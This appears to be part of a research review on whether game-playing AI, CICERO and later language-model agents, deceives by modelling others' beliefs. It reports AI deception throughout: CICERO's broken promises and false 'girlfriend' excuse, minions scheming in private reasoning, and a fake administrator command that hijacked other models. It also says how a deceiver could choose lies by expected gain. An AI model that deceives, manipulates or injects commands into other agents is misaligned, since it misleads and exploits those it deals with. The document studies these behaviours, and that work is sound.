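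Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain CICERO's conduct in one of the league games, because it arranged with Germany to betray England and only then offered England its protection. This order of events is weaker evidence of deception in CICERO than it would be in a human player, because CICERO's intent could in principle have flipped towards England and back again between messages. Nobody can tell whether it did without the intents computed at each moment. This possibility does little to excuse CICERO, though, because people expect an intention to last at least a few minutes, and an agent whose plans reverse that easily will mislead its partners as reliably as a liar.

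*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of CICERO's play against people, counts a commitment broken by an unannounced change of plan as deception. Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark without telling England because France has become a threat. Germany may have meant no harm, but England still plans around a false belief that Germany caused and did not correct. Counting this as deception is reasonable under the functional definition, but CICERO could break many commitments this way without any model of what its partners believed.

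### Which parts concern other minds

CICERO models other players mainly by forecasting their moves. In one example from the CICERO paper, CICERO plays France and asks England to stop fighting. When England agrees, CICERO forecasts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet. In another version, England replies that it can't trust France not to stab it. CICERO then forecasts an attack with about 90% confidence and attacks Edinburgh. CICERO converts England's stated distrust into a probability over England's orders, but doesn't record the distrust itself.

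CICERO also allows for different types of player. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had replaced piKL's single λ with a range of values in an earlier agent that played without messages. They suggested treating each λ as a type of player, from those who play by habit to those who maximise value. CICERO uses six values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the Channel example, with the attack worth 0.05 more, a player with the highest λ attacks about 12% of the time and one with the lowest almost always does. The average probability of attack across all six is about 60%.

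CICERO gives all six types equal weight for every player, rather than working out which type each opponent is. It scales them up in the opening turn and in positions whose value is uncertain, but never adjusts them to a particular person's record. A player's past erratic or treacherous behaviour can affect the forecast only through the conversation and orders that the anchor model takes as input.

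CICERO tracks, at least roughly, who has heard what. If Italy and Austria privately agree on a move to Venice, France shouldn't be able to react to that agreement. The planner therefore takes the other players one at a time. For each, it runs piKL between that player and CICERO using only the conversation the two have shared, while a model that ignores dialogue and needs less compute supplies the moves of the remaining five.

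This pairwise calculation contains the closest thing CICERO has to a model of how another player sees its plans. An article in Communications of the ACM pointed out that what the other players do depends on what they think you will do. The planner accounts for this by having England respond to a stand-in for CICERO, whose moves are based on the shared conversation, the values and the same six types. CICERO chooses its real move using a fixed low λ and all its conversations. The team sampled the stand-in's λ from the mixture because, they explain, other players do not know CICERO's true type. They also state that the value filter tests a message against a recipient who does not know CICERO's planned move.

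In the Channel example, the stand-in attacks with a probability of about 0.60, while the real CICERO has already decided to attack. England's forecast responds to the 0.60 probability. The planner therefore represents France in two different ways, and a successful surprise requires that difference. The planner also treats England as moderately wary, because the stand-in's attack probability reflects the same gains that are available to the real France, and England's forecast takes this into account.

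Even so, no part of CICERO estimates what the particular person playing England believes about its plans. The stand-in describes what a player in England's seat could reasonably expect, given the shared conversation and the average habits of people on webDiplomacy. CICERO discards the stand-in after forecasting England's orders and does not choose messages to change what it expects. The consistency filter comes closest to doing so. According to the supplement, it favours messages that reinforce the partner's perception that CICERO will do what it plans. But the filter uses a general forecast of CICERO's orders, not a record of what this partner has concluded. It also pushes the partner's perception towards the truth, whereas a deceiver would reverse the filter to push it away from the truth.

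### Belief tracking or response model

CICERO's modelling can be read as belief tracking, even if it isn't called that. CICERO updates its forecast of England after every message, separates what England has heard from what it has not, and allows for England not knowing CICERO's real move. According to the supplement, the value filter makes messages "affect outcomes only through beliefs". A human player who did these things would seem to understand England quite well. If a forecast responds to every piece of evidence that would change a person's mind, it is unclear what a separate representation of England's beliefs would add.

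A stored estimate of trust would let CICERO distinguish between different reasons for the same move. England may leave the Channel empty because it trusts France, or because it distrusts France but needs the fleet against Russia. CICERO would forecast the same move in both cases, so it could make the same plan for the turn. But a promise that reassures a trusting England would not reassure a suspicious one, and the two would behave very differently after a betrayal. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how dialogue might affect a relationship over the course of a game. Without an estimate of trust, CICERO could not plan to build trust before a betrayal or repair it afterwards.

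Changing what a listener knows, as when Ben's connection dropped in the Werewolf game, would expose the same limits in CICERO. It would handle the easy case, in which England was never part of a conversation, because the pairwise planner leaves that conversation out. If England's connection failed before one of CICERO's messages arrived, the planner would still plan as if England had read it, since the forecasting model's inputs include the message but not whether anyone saw it. CICERO would make the opposite mistake with leaks, which are common in Diplomacy. If Germany showed England a message from CICERO, CICERO would keep forecasting England's moves as if England had not seen it, at least until England said something that revealed it had.

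The anchor model, like any trained network, may have learned to represent beliefs without being designed to. The Belgium example is evidence against it tracking beliefs carefully, since Russia's false thanks would hardly have changed the output of a model that kept track of what England had agreed to.

The supplement also contains simulated games that show an agent may need to model little about other players to influence them. In one set, six of the seven players were imitation agents, which choose moves and messages by copying people without any planning. CICERO's average score against them was 32.0% normally, 35.5% without the intents that link its messages to its plans, and 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so the extra messages won them over. Against six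 copies of CICERO, whose planning checks every forecast against the players' interests, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

On balance, the response-model reading fits the design better. CICERO predicts what people will do after a message, and its designers built in by hand two facts about what people can know: who took part in each conversation, and that nobody else sees CICERO's orders in advance. These give it more than a link between messages and moves, and they are enough for it to profit from another player's mistaken expectations. But it does not estimate self-suspicion for any player.

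## How much CICERO deceived people in Diplomacy

CICERO's design makes it likely to abandon promises but unlikely to tell calculated lies. How often it misled people can only be judged from its games, and two sets provide evidence. Meta released the messages from CICERO's 40 league games, and critics searched them for deception. A group from the University of Maryland and elsewhere then ran 24 new games and counted broken promises, suspected lies and successful persuasion.

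### Cases from the league games

In the CICERO paper, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, posted that it would "never intentionally backstab", but that it sometimes changes its mind. Park and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that both claims were false. They argued that an honest player must mean a commitment when making it and then keep it, and that CICERO failed on both counts.

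In their most striking case, CICERO played France. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a popular version of the same argument, adds that people were playing England and Germany. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany to go ahead, saying, "England thinks I'm supporting him". It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

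Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. For it to have been a change of mind, CICERO would have had to switch to siding with England and then switch back. Switching back is easy to explain. If England believes the promise, CICERO will forecast that England is more likely to leave the area unguarded, which makes attacking more profitable. CICERO can therefore make a promise sincerely and break it because the other player believed it. It is harder to explain why CICERO would have dropped the attack just after arranging it. A generous offer from England might have persuaded it to, but Park and colleagues don't describe one.

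There are two other innocent explanations, both technical. The separate machine that handled the conversation with England may have been working from an outdated plan. That could explain a promise made moments after the deal with Germany, but not one made well after it. The dialogue network may also have written something that didn't match the plan. When the developers tested their consistency filter on messages from an early version, 7 of the roughly 760 messages that passed contradicted the plan. At that rate, about one message per league game would have done so. Experts judged 7% of unfiltered messages from a later version inconsistent with the plan, so four or five a game would get past the filter if it caught the same share of them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally contradicted its plans.

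CICERO sent 5,277 messages in the league, so even the lower rate would produce dozens of contradictions, including a few that look like scheming to anyone searching for it. Park and colleagues report selected cases, not a rate. They may well be right about the North Sea, but that case can't show how often CICERO deceived other players.

The remark about England is the closest CICERO comes in these cases to stating another player's belief, and it was correct. The dialogue network reads CICERO's conversations with all six other players, so its input included England's acceptance when it wrote to Germany. It was also trained on millions of human messages, and conspirators presumably write similar remarks to each other quite often. The remark is therefore some evidence that the language model could pick up a belief from a conversation. But the planner, which decided the attack, stores no beliefs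 of that kind.

The other broken agreements look much more like changes of mind. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Because the promise came first, CICERO may have meant it at the time. In another game, CICERO was playing Austria and attacked Russia, a human player, despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains from Turkey and then turn on Austria.

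If that was the real reason, CICERO broke the agreement because it forecast a betrayal, which is how its planner is supposed to work. However, nothing in CICERO connects what it writes about past moves to the calculation that produced them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their intents could not control how it explained its own actions. The dialogue network may just have imitated the excuses Diplomacy players give after a stab, which were plentiful in its training data. Even taken at face value, the excuse is about what Russia would do, not what Russia believed.

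When CICERO came back from a ten-minute infrastructure failure during a game, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Replanning does not explain this falsehood, because the message did not concern any move. CICERO's honesty training tied its messages to its planned orders, but its small talk only imitated what people write. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. It may have, but the other players already had little reason to suspect an AI, because Meta had not told them that one of their opponents was one. Meta's experimental design was therefore mainly responsible for their false belief that CICERO was human.

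### Meta's defence

Meta defended CICERO before Park and colleagues published their preprint in August 2023. In December 2022, MetaAI_Official pointed to changes of plan and argued that the best players seldom lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built.

Andrew Goff, a top Diplomacy player who worked on CICERO, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO played better when it didn't lie, even when that meant telling its victims that it was attacking them. He said the language model had to overcome all the lying in its training data to become good. Goff thought honesty about tactics did little harm because nobody believes an enemy's stated moves. The victim assumes a lie, then suspects a trick, then a double bluff, and ends up ignoring the message. Telling the truth about an attack also makes a player more credible when promising peace.

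This is a good reason to expect few outright lies from a strong player in a game where everyone is wary. But Goff's account doesn't quite fit the finished system. The team built a filter to stop CICERO from giving away its plans, and in 127 test situations, experts preferred the messages the filter let through 62% of the time. Goff also said that CICERO had learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, although it usually answered direct questions honestly. A player can do a lot of damage by withholding information, as in the North Sea game, where England had no reason to ask whether its protector was about to invade.

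Vice went further than Goff and stated that CICERO does not lie. CICERO's false claim to have a girlfriend refutes that. The developers' description of CICERO as "largely honest" is easier to defend, but checking it requires counting how often CICERO deceived people.

### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. CICERO wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages sent. Unlike the league players, these people knew they would play against a machine, but not which countries it controlled.

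CICERO agents won 20 of the 24 games. They held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Supply centre counts are more convincing evidence of CICERO's skill. With each of the seven countries, CICERO finished with more centres on average than people did, though the gap ranged from large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) to small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

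To find broken promises, the researchers first had to turn English into moves. They trained a parser on Diplomacy messages to produce a structured representation of what each message proposes or promises. Suppose that England suggests Germany should move a fleet to Sweden and Germany agrees. The parser should extract the German move to Sweden, and agreeing to a proposal counts as promising it. The test for a broken commitment is then whether the promised move *a* appears in the speaker's final orders:

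broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in the speaker's final orders, and 0 otherwise

If Germany sends the fleet to Norway or Denmark instead, it has broken a commitment. For persuasion, the researchers also needed to know what the listener had meant to do before the conversation. They asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took CICERO's from its own logs. A suggested move *a* counts as successful persuasion under this rule:

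persuasion = 1 if *a* is in the listener's final orders but was not in the listener's initial plan, and 0 otherwise

So if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea and goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
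| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | 7.0% |

CICERO and people broke about the same number of commitments per player per game, about 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. People broke commitments at about twice CICERO's rate per message, which seems to support Meta, but CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for people. Neither measure gives the share of promises that each side broke, since most messages contain no promise.

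The detector also makes many mistakes. The researchers checked it against expert judgement on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and the experts agreed with only 20, a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 of the 28 messages the experts picked out, so its recall was 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to a retreat on condition that its unit in Serbia was dislodged. The parser treated this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a betrayal when Italy didn't go there.

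The effect of the detector's errors on the comparison depends on whose messages cause them. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages that the experts had cleared. If that rate is the same for everyone, subtracting it leaves rates of about 0.36% for CICERO's messages to humans and about 1.1% for people's messages to each other, which makes CICERO look even better by comparison. But the parser sometimes wrongly extracts moves from short replies such as "Sure". If people write more of those than CICERO does, parser errors could explain some or all of the difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues pooled all the senders in their check, so their figures don't show whether the error rate differed between CICERO and people. CICERO probably still broke its word somewhat less often per message than people did.

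Even with a perfect parser, the detector would miss a lot of deception. When a player agrees to a proposal, the detector looks for that proposal only in the previous message, and it recognises only specific moves. When a human playing Italy falsely told CICERO, playing Turkey, that they were open to an alliance, the detector found nothing to compare with Italy's orders. It would probably also miss CICERO's promise to defend England, because the promise named a condition rather than a move. It also cannot detect deception by silence, such as keeping quiet about a planned attack, which CICERO's filters encouraged.

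### Lies people told and lies they suspected

The human players also labelled their own messages as they sent them. They marked 318 as lies, 273 to CICERO and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing by the messages each kind of opponent received gives about 5% and 2%, a smaller but still clear gap. The researchers think people lied more to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief would have been largely correct, since CICERO kept no record of trust.

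There is no equivalent figure for CICERO, because it cannot label its messages as lies and nobody else could do so from the text alone. The closest substitute is to compare each promise with CICERO's plan at the time. Its logs contained plans, but the study used them only as the starting point for measuring persuasion. Comparing them with the promises would resolve much of the dispute between Meta and Park and colleagues, because it would separate promises that CICERO dropped later from promises that contradicted its plan from the start.

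Players also marked the incoming messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. This difference is little evidence that CICERO was less honest, because suspicion was almost useless as a guide to lying. Between human players, 162 messages aroused suspicion, and only 5 of them were lies according to their senders. Since 2% of the messages were lies, picking 162 at random would have caught about three.

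Expert judges did not agree with the players either. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, but only 3 messages were marked by both. Some of the disagreement comes from timing. One person playing France marked a promise to keep out of Burgundy as true and then moved there, possibly having decided to do so only after sending the message. The experts could see that the promise was broken, but not what the player intended when he wrote it. Much of the rest probably comes from lies about feelings and alliances, which don't show up in the orders.

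People distrusted CICERO about twice as much as they distrusted one another, but this may have been because its manner seemed odd rather than because of what it did. Players got better at identifying the machines as the game went on. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 by the end of the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong accusations and missed machines. In a survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that the AI had.

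CICERO and people both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often with human listeners. The detector works better for persuasion, with a precision of 0.81. CICERO may be a worse persuader, or people may discount advice that they think comes from a machine. The league players didn't know they were talking to a machine and may have been easier to persuade. People also persuaded CICERO less often than they persuaded each other, which is expected because CICERO checks every suggestion against its own estimate of the consequences.

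Persuasion in this sense is not the same as deception. If England talks Germany into a move that is good for both of them, nobody has a false belief. The measure also counts the speaker as persuasive whenever the listener makes the suggested move, even if the listener made it because of a third player's offer or a second look at the map.

More importantly for mind modelling, the study did not measure players' beliefs before or after any message. Wongkamjan and colleagues explain that measuring deception itself would require estimating how England's beliefs changed when Germany deceived it, and they leave that to later work. The 0.76% is therefore a rate of unkept promises, and how many people believed them is unknown.

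### How far the conversation helped CICERO win

If CICERO won by manipulating people, its messages should have improved its results. Some researchers doubted from the start that they had. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the researcher Jonathan Gratch called the system impressive but questioned how much its dialogue had contributed compared with its planning.

Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play one another in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three could write freely in English in 60 games and send only messages about moves in another 60. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old human games, matched by country and year. The researchers then estimated how much the type of message and the country played each added to the final number of supply centres.

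Messages restricted to moves were the best type, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could easily be zero. Being randomly assigned France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 supply centres, 14 times as much.

The result is strong evidence that CICERO can win through planning without much help from its messages, but its opponents were all copies of CICERO, which are unusually hard to persuade. By contrast, extra messages easily persuaded the imitation agents in the developers' simulations. People are probably harder to persuade than the imitation agents but easier than CICERO. A better test would be for CICERO to play against people without sending messages. The researchers planned a version of this, with 5 to 10 games in which CICERO could send people only messages about moves.

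Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) that CICERO's talk over the course of a game was "garbage" that repeated what Diplomacy players had said before and did not reflect what it was doing. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own count, in which CICERO's promises matched its orders at least as often per message as people's did. Perhaps most of the messages he had in mind contained no promises. May also said that CICERO wins because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and knows which moves to make. That explanation fits the self-play results well.

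### Judging a lie by what it would gain

CICERO may have told few calculated lies, but its value model, which estimates each player's final score, is very useful for recognising them. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the model to detect deceptive proposals, which they describe as offers that look good to the victim, hurt the victim when the other side breaks its word, and help the deceiver.

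In their example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia, which Austria promises to keep there. Italy could instead attack Vienna, and Austria could instead use the opportunity to attack Trieste, where Italy has a unit. The method calculates three differences in expected score:

| Quantity | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's score if it supports Austria, minus its score if it attacks Vienna, assuming Austria keeps its promise | 0.054 |
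| Switch | Italy's score if it supports Austria and Austria keeps its promise, minus its score if Austria attacks Trieste | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's score when it attacks Trieste with Italy supporting it, minus its score when Italy attacks Vienna | 0.011 |

An average player's final score on this scale is about 0.14, and Italy could lose most of that by trusting Austria. The researchers fed the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording into a small neural network. They trained it on human games in which the players had labelled their own lies.

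On 1,000 further messages, 80 of them lies, the network flagged 20 and was right about 19, giving it a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that could be turned into moves, and parsing errors caused it to miss the other 20. When tested only on messages that explicitly proposed moves, its recall rose to 0.41 and its precision fell to 0.87. The players who had received the messages caught a fifth of the lies and were right about a quarter of the time when they suspected one. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages.

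The researchers also ran the detector on a much larger set of online games, including some of CICERO's. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders confirmed 73% of those. The set includes messages from both people and CICERO, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how often CICERO deceived people. It is also unclear how much the detector's success depends on the three values rather than the wording, because the main comparison doesn't include the same network without the values.

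Bait, switch and edge describe outcomes. Bait comes closest to describing a belief, since it measures how attractive the offer would be to an Italy that believed it. But the method assumes that Italy believes the offer, so bait is the same whether Italy trusts Austria completely or no longer reads its messages. A deceiver could use the same calculations to find lies with a large bait and a large edge without estimating what its target thinks.

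Such a deceiver would do well against trusting players. A wary Italy might notice that the offer was too good to be true, and then a bigger offer would make the lie less convincing. To judge how large an offer can get before it arouses suspicion, the deceiver would need experience of how people react to such offers, or an estimate of how suspicious this Italy already is.

### What CICERO's record supports

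CICERO modelled how its opponents would respond, but it did not estimate what they believed. It is sometimes cited as an example of deception without mind modelling. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* contrasts it with agents that deliberately target other players' reasoning, and describes it as having learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent, which is a slight overstatement.

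CICERO played very well, badly misled some of the people it played with, and probably broke promises no more often than they did. Everything it did in these games could have come from forecasts of orders, a language model trained on human negotiation, and plans that changed too easily. Only its remark about what England thought suggests anything more, and one accurate sentence is weak evidence because the dialogue network had the relevant conversation in its input.

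## How often language-model agents deceive successfully, and how easily they are fooled

CICERO needed a planner built for Diplomacy and a dialogue network trained on human games, but general-purpose language models can play Diplomacy and hidden-role games from a text description of the rules and the game so far. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of games between them. Most of these studies count wins, broken promises, lies or correct votes. In such counts, a high success rate can come from a skilful deceiver or a gullible target.

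### Winning at Blood on the Clocktower

Models improved quickly at Blood on the Clocktower during 2026. In this game, one evil player is the Demon, who secretly kills someone each night, and the other evil players are the Demon's minions. The good players, known as the town, win if they execute the Demon after a daytime vote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), ranked models on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the whole town and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came out about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Elo system, which comes from chess, converts a gap in ratings into an expected share of wins:

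expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92

Astra should therefore win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6.

Patel's rating combines a model's games as the town with its games as the evil team, so it depends on detecting lies as much as telling them. The leaderboard Clocktower Radio, which has pairs of models play mirrored games, lists the two win rates separately. Kimi K2.6 is rated 1747 and wins 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is rated 1743 but wins 88% as good and only 58% as evil. Two models with nearly the same overall rating may therefore differ a lot as deceivers, although with 34 and 26 matches, the gap between these two models' evil win rates could easily be chance.

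A separate win rate for the evil team would also reflect its opponents' weaknesses. The good players in Patel's games are all copies of one model, so they probably share its blind spots, and a story that convinces one is likely to convince the others. The evil team therefore has less reason to track who believes what than it would against people who think differently from one another.

Patel also describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against a town of Opus 4.6 copies. The town correctly suspected Jules of being the Demon. One minion had a power that would make her the new Demon if Jules died, and she noted in her private reasoning that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". She joined the calls to execute Jules and publicly proposed that, if the game continued after his death, the town should execute Harper next. Harper was the Saint, a good character whose execution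 makes the evil team win immediately. The game normally ends when the Demon dies, so a town unaware of the minion's power would conclude that Jules had been innocent and that Harper had misled them. Harper agreed to the proposal, and Jules used his last words to support it.

In another of Patel's games, the Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who might be evil. An Astra minion, whose power did not require him to stay alive, offered to sacrifice himself by having the Demon accuse him. He added that this would work especially well if the town had an Undertaker, who learns the true character of an executed player. The town executed the minion, the Undertaker confirmed that he was evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table and won the game with the evil team.

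In one plot, a minion relied on the town not learning that the Demon had changed. In the other, a minion hoped that a good player would learn something true and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A habit of accusing unpopular players would not produce either plan. The minions' reasoning resembles belief tracking more closely than anything in CICERO's planner does.

However, Patel chose these plots from hundreds of games because they were impressive, so they cannot show how often an evil player misjudged what the town knew, or how often the evil team won without thinking about it. Both thoughts also follow from the rules of the game and concern the town as a whole, so they do not show that an agent kept separate estimates of what each player believed. The reasoning a model writes down may also not be what determined its move.

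### Patience and evasion

More reasoning seems to make evil players more willing to earn trust before they sabotage. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon and varied how long they reasoned before acting. An evil player on an early mission can sabotage it or let it succeed to earn trust. In 18 games designed to compare reasoning levels, evil players let early missions succeed in none of 6 games at low effort, 5 of 6 at medium effort and 4 of 6 at high effort. In 76 other five-player games, all at low effort, they did so in 27 (36%).

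This strategy is well known among human players, who call it the "sleeper agent", so GPT-5.1 may have learned it from text. It doesn't require estimating what any particular player believes, because a successful mission makes everyone on the team look better. An evil player who tracked beliefs would also time the sabotage, waiting longer when the others were still suspicious. Ellawela's count shows how often evil players used the strategy, but not whether they adjusted it to what the others believed.

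Ellawela also made the targets warier by giving some agents notes from earlier games, including who had been evil. In a series of 50 games, agents began to warn one another against trusting familiar pairs. One pointed out that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time. Players with good reputations still got onto teams about 46% more often than those with poor ones. The five agents thus kept relying on reputations despite their own warnings, which a deceiver who first builds a good reputation could exploit.

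Agents that mislead others often do so without stating anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 simulated games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members and survivors discuss whom to eject. The impostors deceived mostly by equivocating, or giving vague or evasive answers, and their deceptive speech gave them no consistent advantage. Under suspicion, they made slightly more factual assertions than the crew did. An agent that does not know what its listeners have seen can avoid contradicting them by answering vaguely. Equivocation is therefore at least as consistent with a failure to track listeners' beliefs as with cunning, though an agent that tracks those beliefs carefully might also equivocate.

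### Broken promises and a false command in Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose models play full Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. The model under test always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six powers.

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages of four models over eight games each. A second GPT-4o judge checked whether the model's later orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average, and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages.

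The rates vary by type of promise:

| Type of promise | Share broken, range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10–30% |
| Defence (non-aggression) | 19–49% |
| Joint attack | 60–78% |
| Support for another power's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some grasp of what they would give up by keeping a promise, since they keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. But incompetence would also produce this pattern, and some of the apparent betrayals may be failed attempts to help. A power can keep a promise of neutrality without issuing any particular order, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order that matches another player's move. Models in the main benchmark issued invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time, and the researchers rewrote the prompts partly to fix invalid support orders.

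The judging is also uncertain. Three GPT-4o judges that differed only in their randomness settings agreed on 84% of 50 messages. Because they were all the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

Negotiation did not clearly help the strongest player, OpenAI's o3. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could send messages, but by only 0.65 points, well within chance, when everyone could. The model stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that these friendly relations made it reluctant to attack its allies, which would mean that a model can be good at winning trust but poor at exploiting it.

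A separate experiment tested persuasion in a position where all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

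In the most revealing method, Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege". This succeeded 31% of the time. Only the sender's name changed between recipients, so Turkey did not need to know whether France felt threatened or Russia was looking for an ally. The command worked because Mistral-Small had trouble distinguishing other players' messages from instructions it had to follow.

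The success rate for lies also doesn't show that the lies caused false beliefs. A power could become friendlier towards Turkey because it wanted help against someone else, without believing what Turkey had said.

### Whether other players notice

A hidden-role deceiver also has to avoid giving itself away. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared how well models and people do this. GPT-4o agents played 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafia members among ten players, and the human data came from 28 games played online under similar rules. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts with the roles removed and named the two players it thought were mafia. The table shows how often it got at least one right, by the number of days of each game it read.

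| Days read | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 57% |
| 3 | 69% | 74% |
| 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 63% (5 of 8) |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people, but their evidence is weak. Random guessing would have found at least one mafia member in 38% of the GPT-4o games and 40% of the human games, which had slightly fewer players on average. The overall figures cover 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 87 human ones, many of them longer or shorter versions of the same games. Seven more correct guesses on the GPT-4o transcripts would have closed the gap with the human ones.

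Players also said far more in one set of games than in the other. The GPT-4o players made about 269 statements a game, averaging 110 words each, while the people made about 73, averaging 6 words. Kao and colleagues considered whether the longer text had confused the detector, but rejected this because its accuracy rose as it read more days of the game. However, more days also bring more votes and deaths to reason from, so accuracy could rise even if long-winded players were harder to judge.

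Even if GPT-4o does blend in better, the cause may not be deliberate deception. The detector wrongly accused one innocent player partly for suggesting that others were steering the conversation, which it labeled a typical mafia tactic. If GPT-4o talks about voting patterns and subtle steering in every role, its mafia members will be hard to find even if they make no effort to hide. The study also did not measure how well GPT-4o deceives people, since a language model judged both the GPT-4o and the human deceivers.

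In other models, the role does show in what a player says. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. It compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles because their duties change what they talk about. Five language models tried to judge whether a single statement came from a wolf or a villager, after seeing two labelled examples of each from the same speaker model in other games. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players in a game lack such labelled examples, but they hear many statements, so small clues in each one could add up.

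Cui and colleagues also gave six models the same public conversation and varied the role and instructions. The models used more words expressing certainty when told that they were wolves who should speak as villagers than when told that they were villagers. The researchers stress that none of this measures lying, because a wolf can state facts and a villager can be wrong.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure lying in 100 games of Werewolf by having each player report privately, after speaking, whether the statement had been deceptive. The other players judged it too. The paper's summary gives the werewolves' rate of deception as 31% of turns, but in the breakdown by role, werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%). Villagers, who have no secret role to protect, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%).

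The villagers' figure shows why speakers' own reports are an unreliable measure of deception. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving something out, which counted as deception. A model might also label a lie as honest, or become more likely to see deception in its own words because the prompt keeps asking about it. The game record is a better standard for claims about roles.

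The self-reports also make the other players look better at detection than they were. When these players called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, but speakers had labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so 69% of random flags would also have been correct. The players caught only 48% of the statements labelled deceptive, and their overall accuracy was 52%, compared with the 69% they would have reached by calling every statement deceptive.

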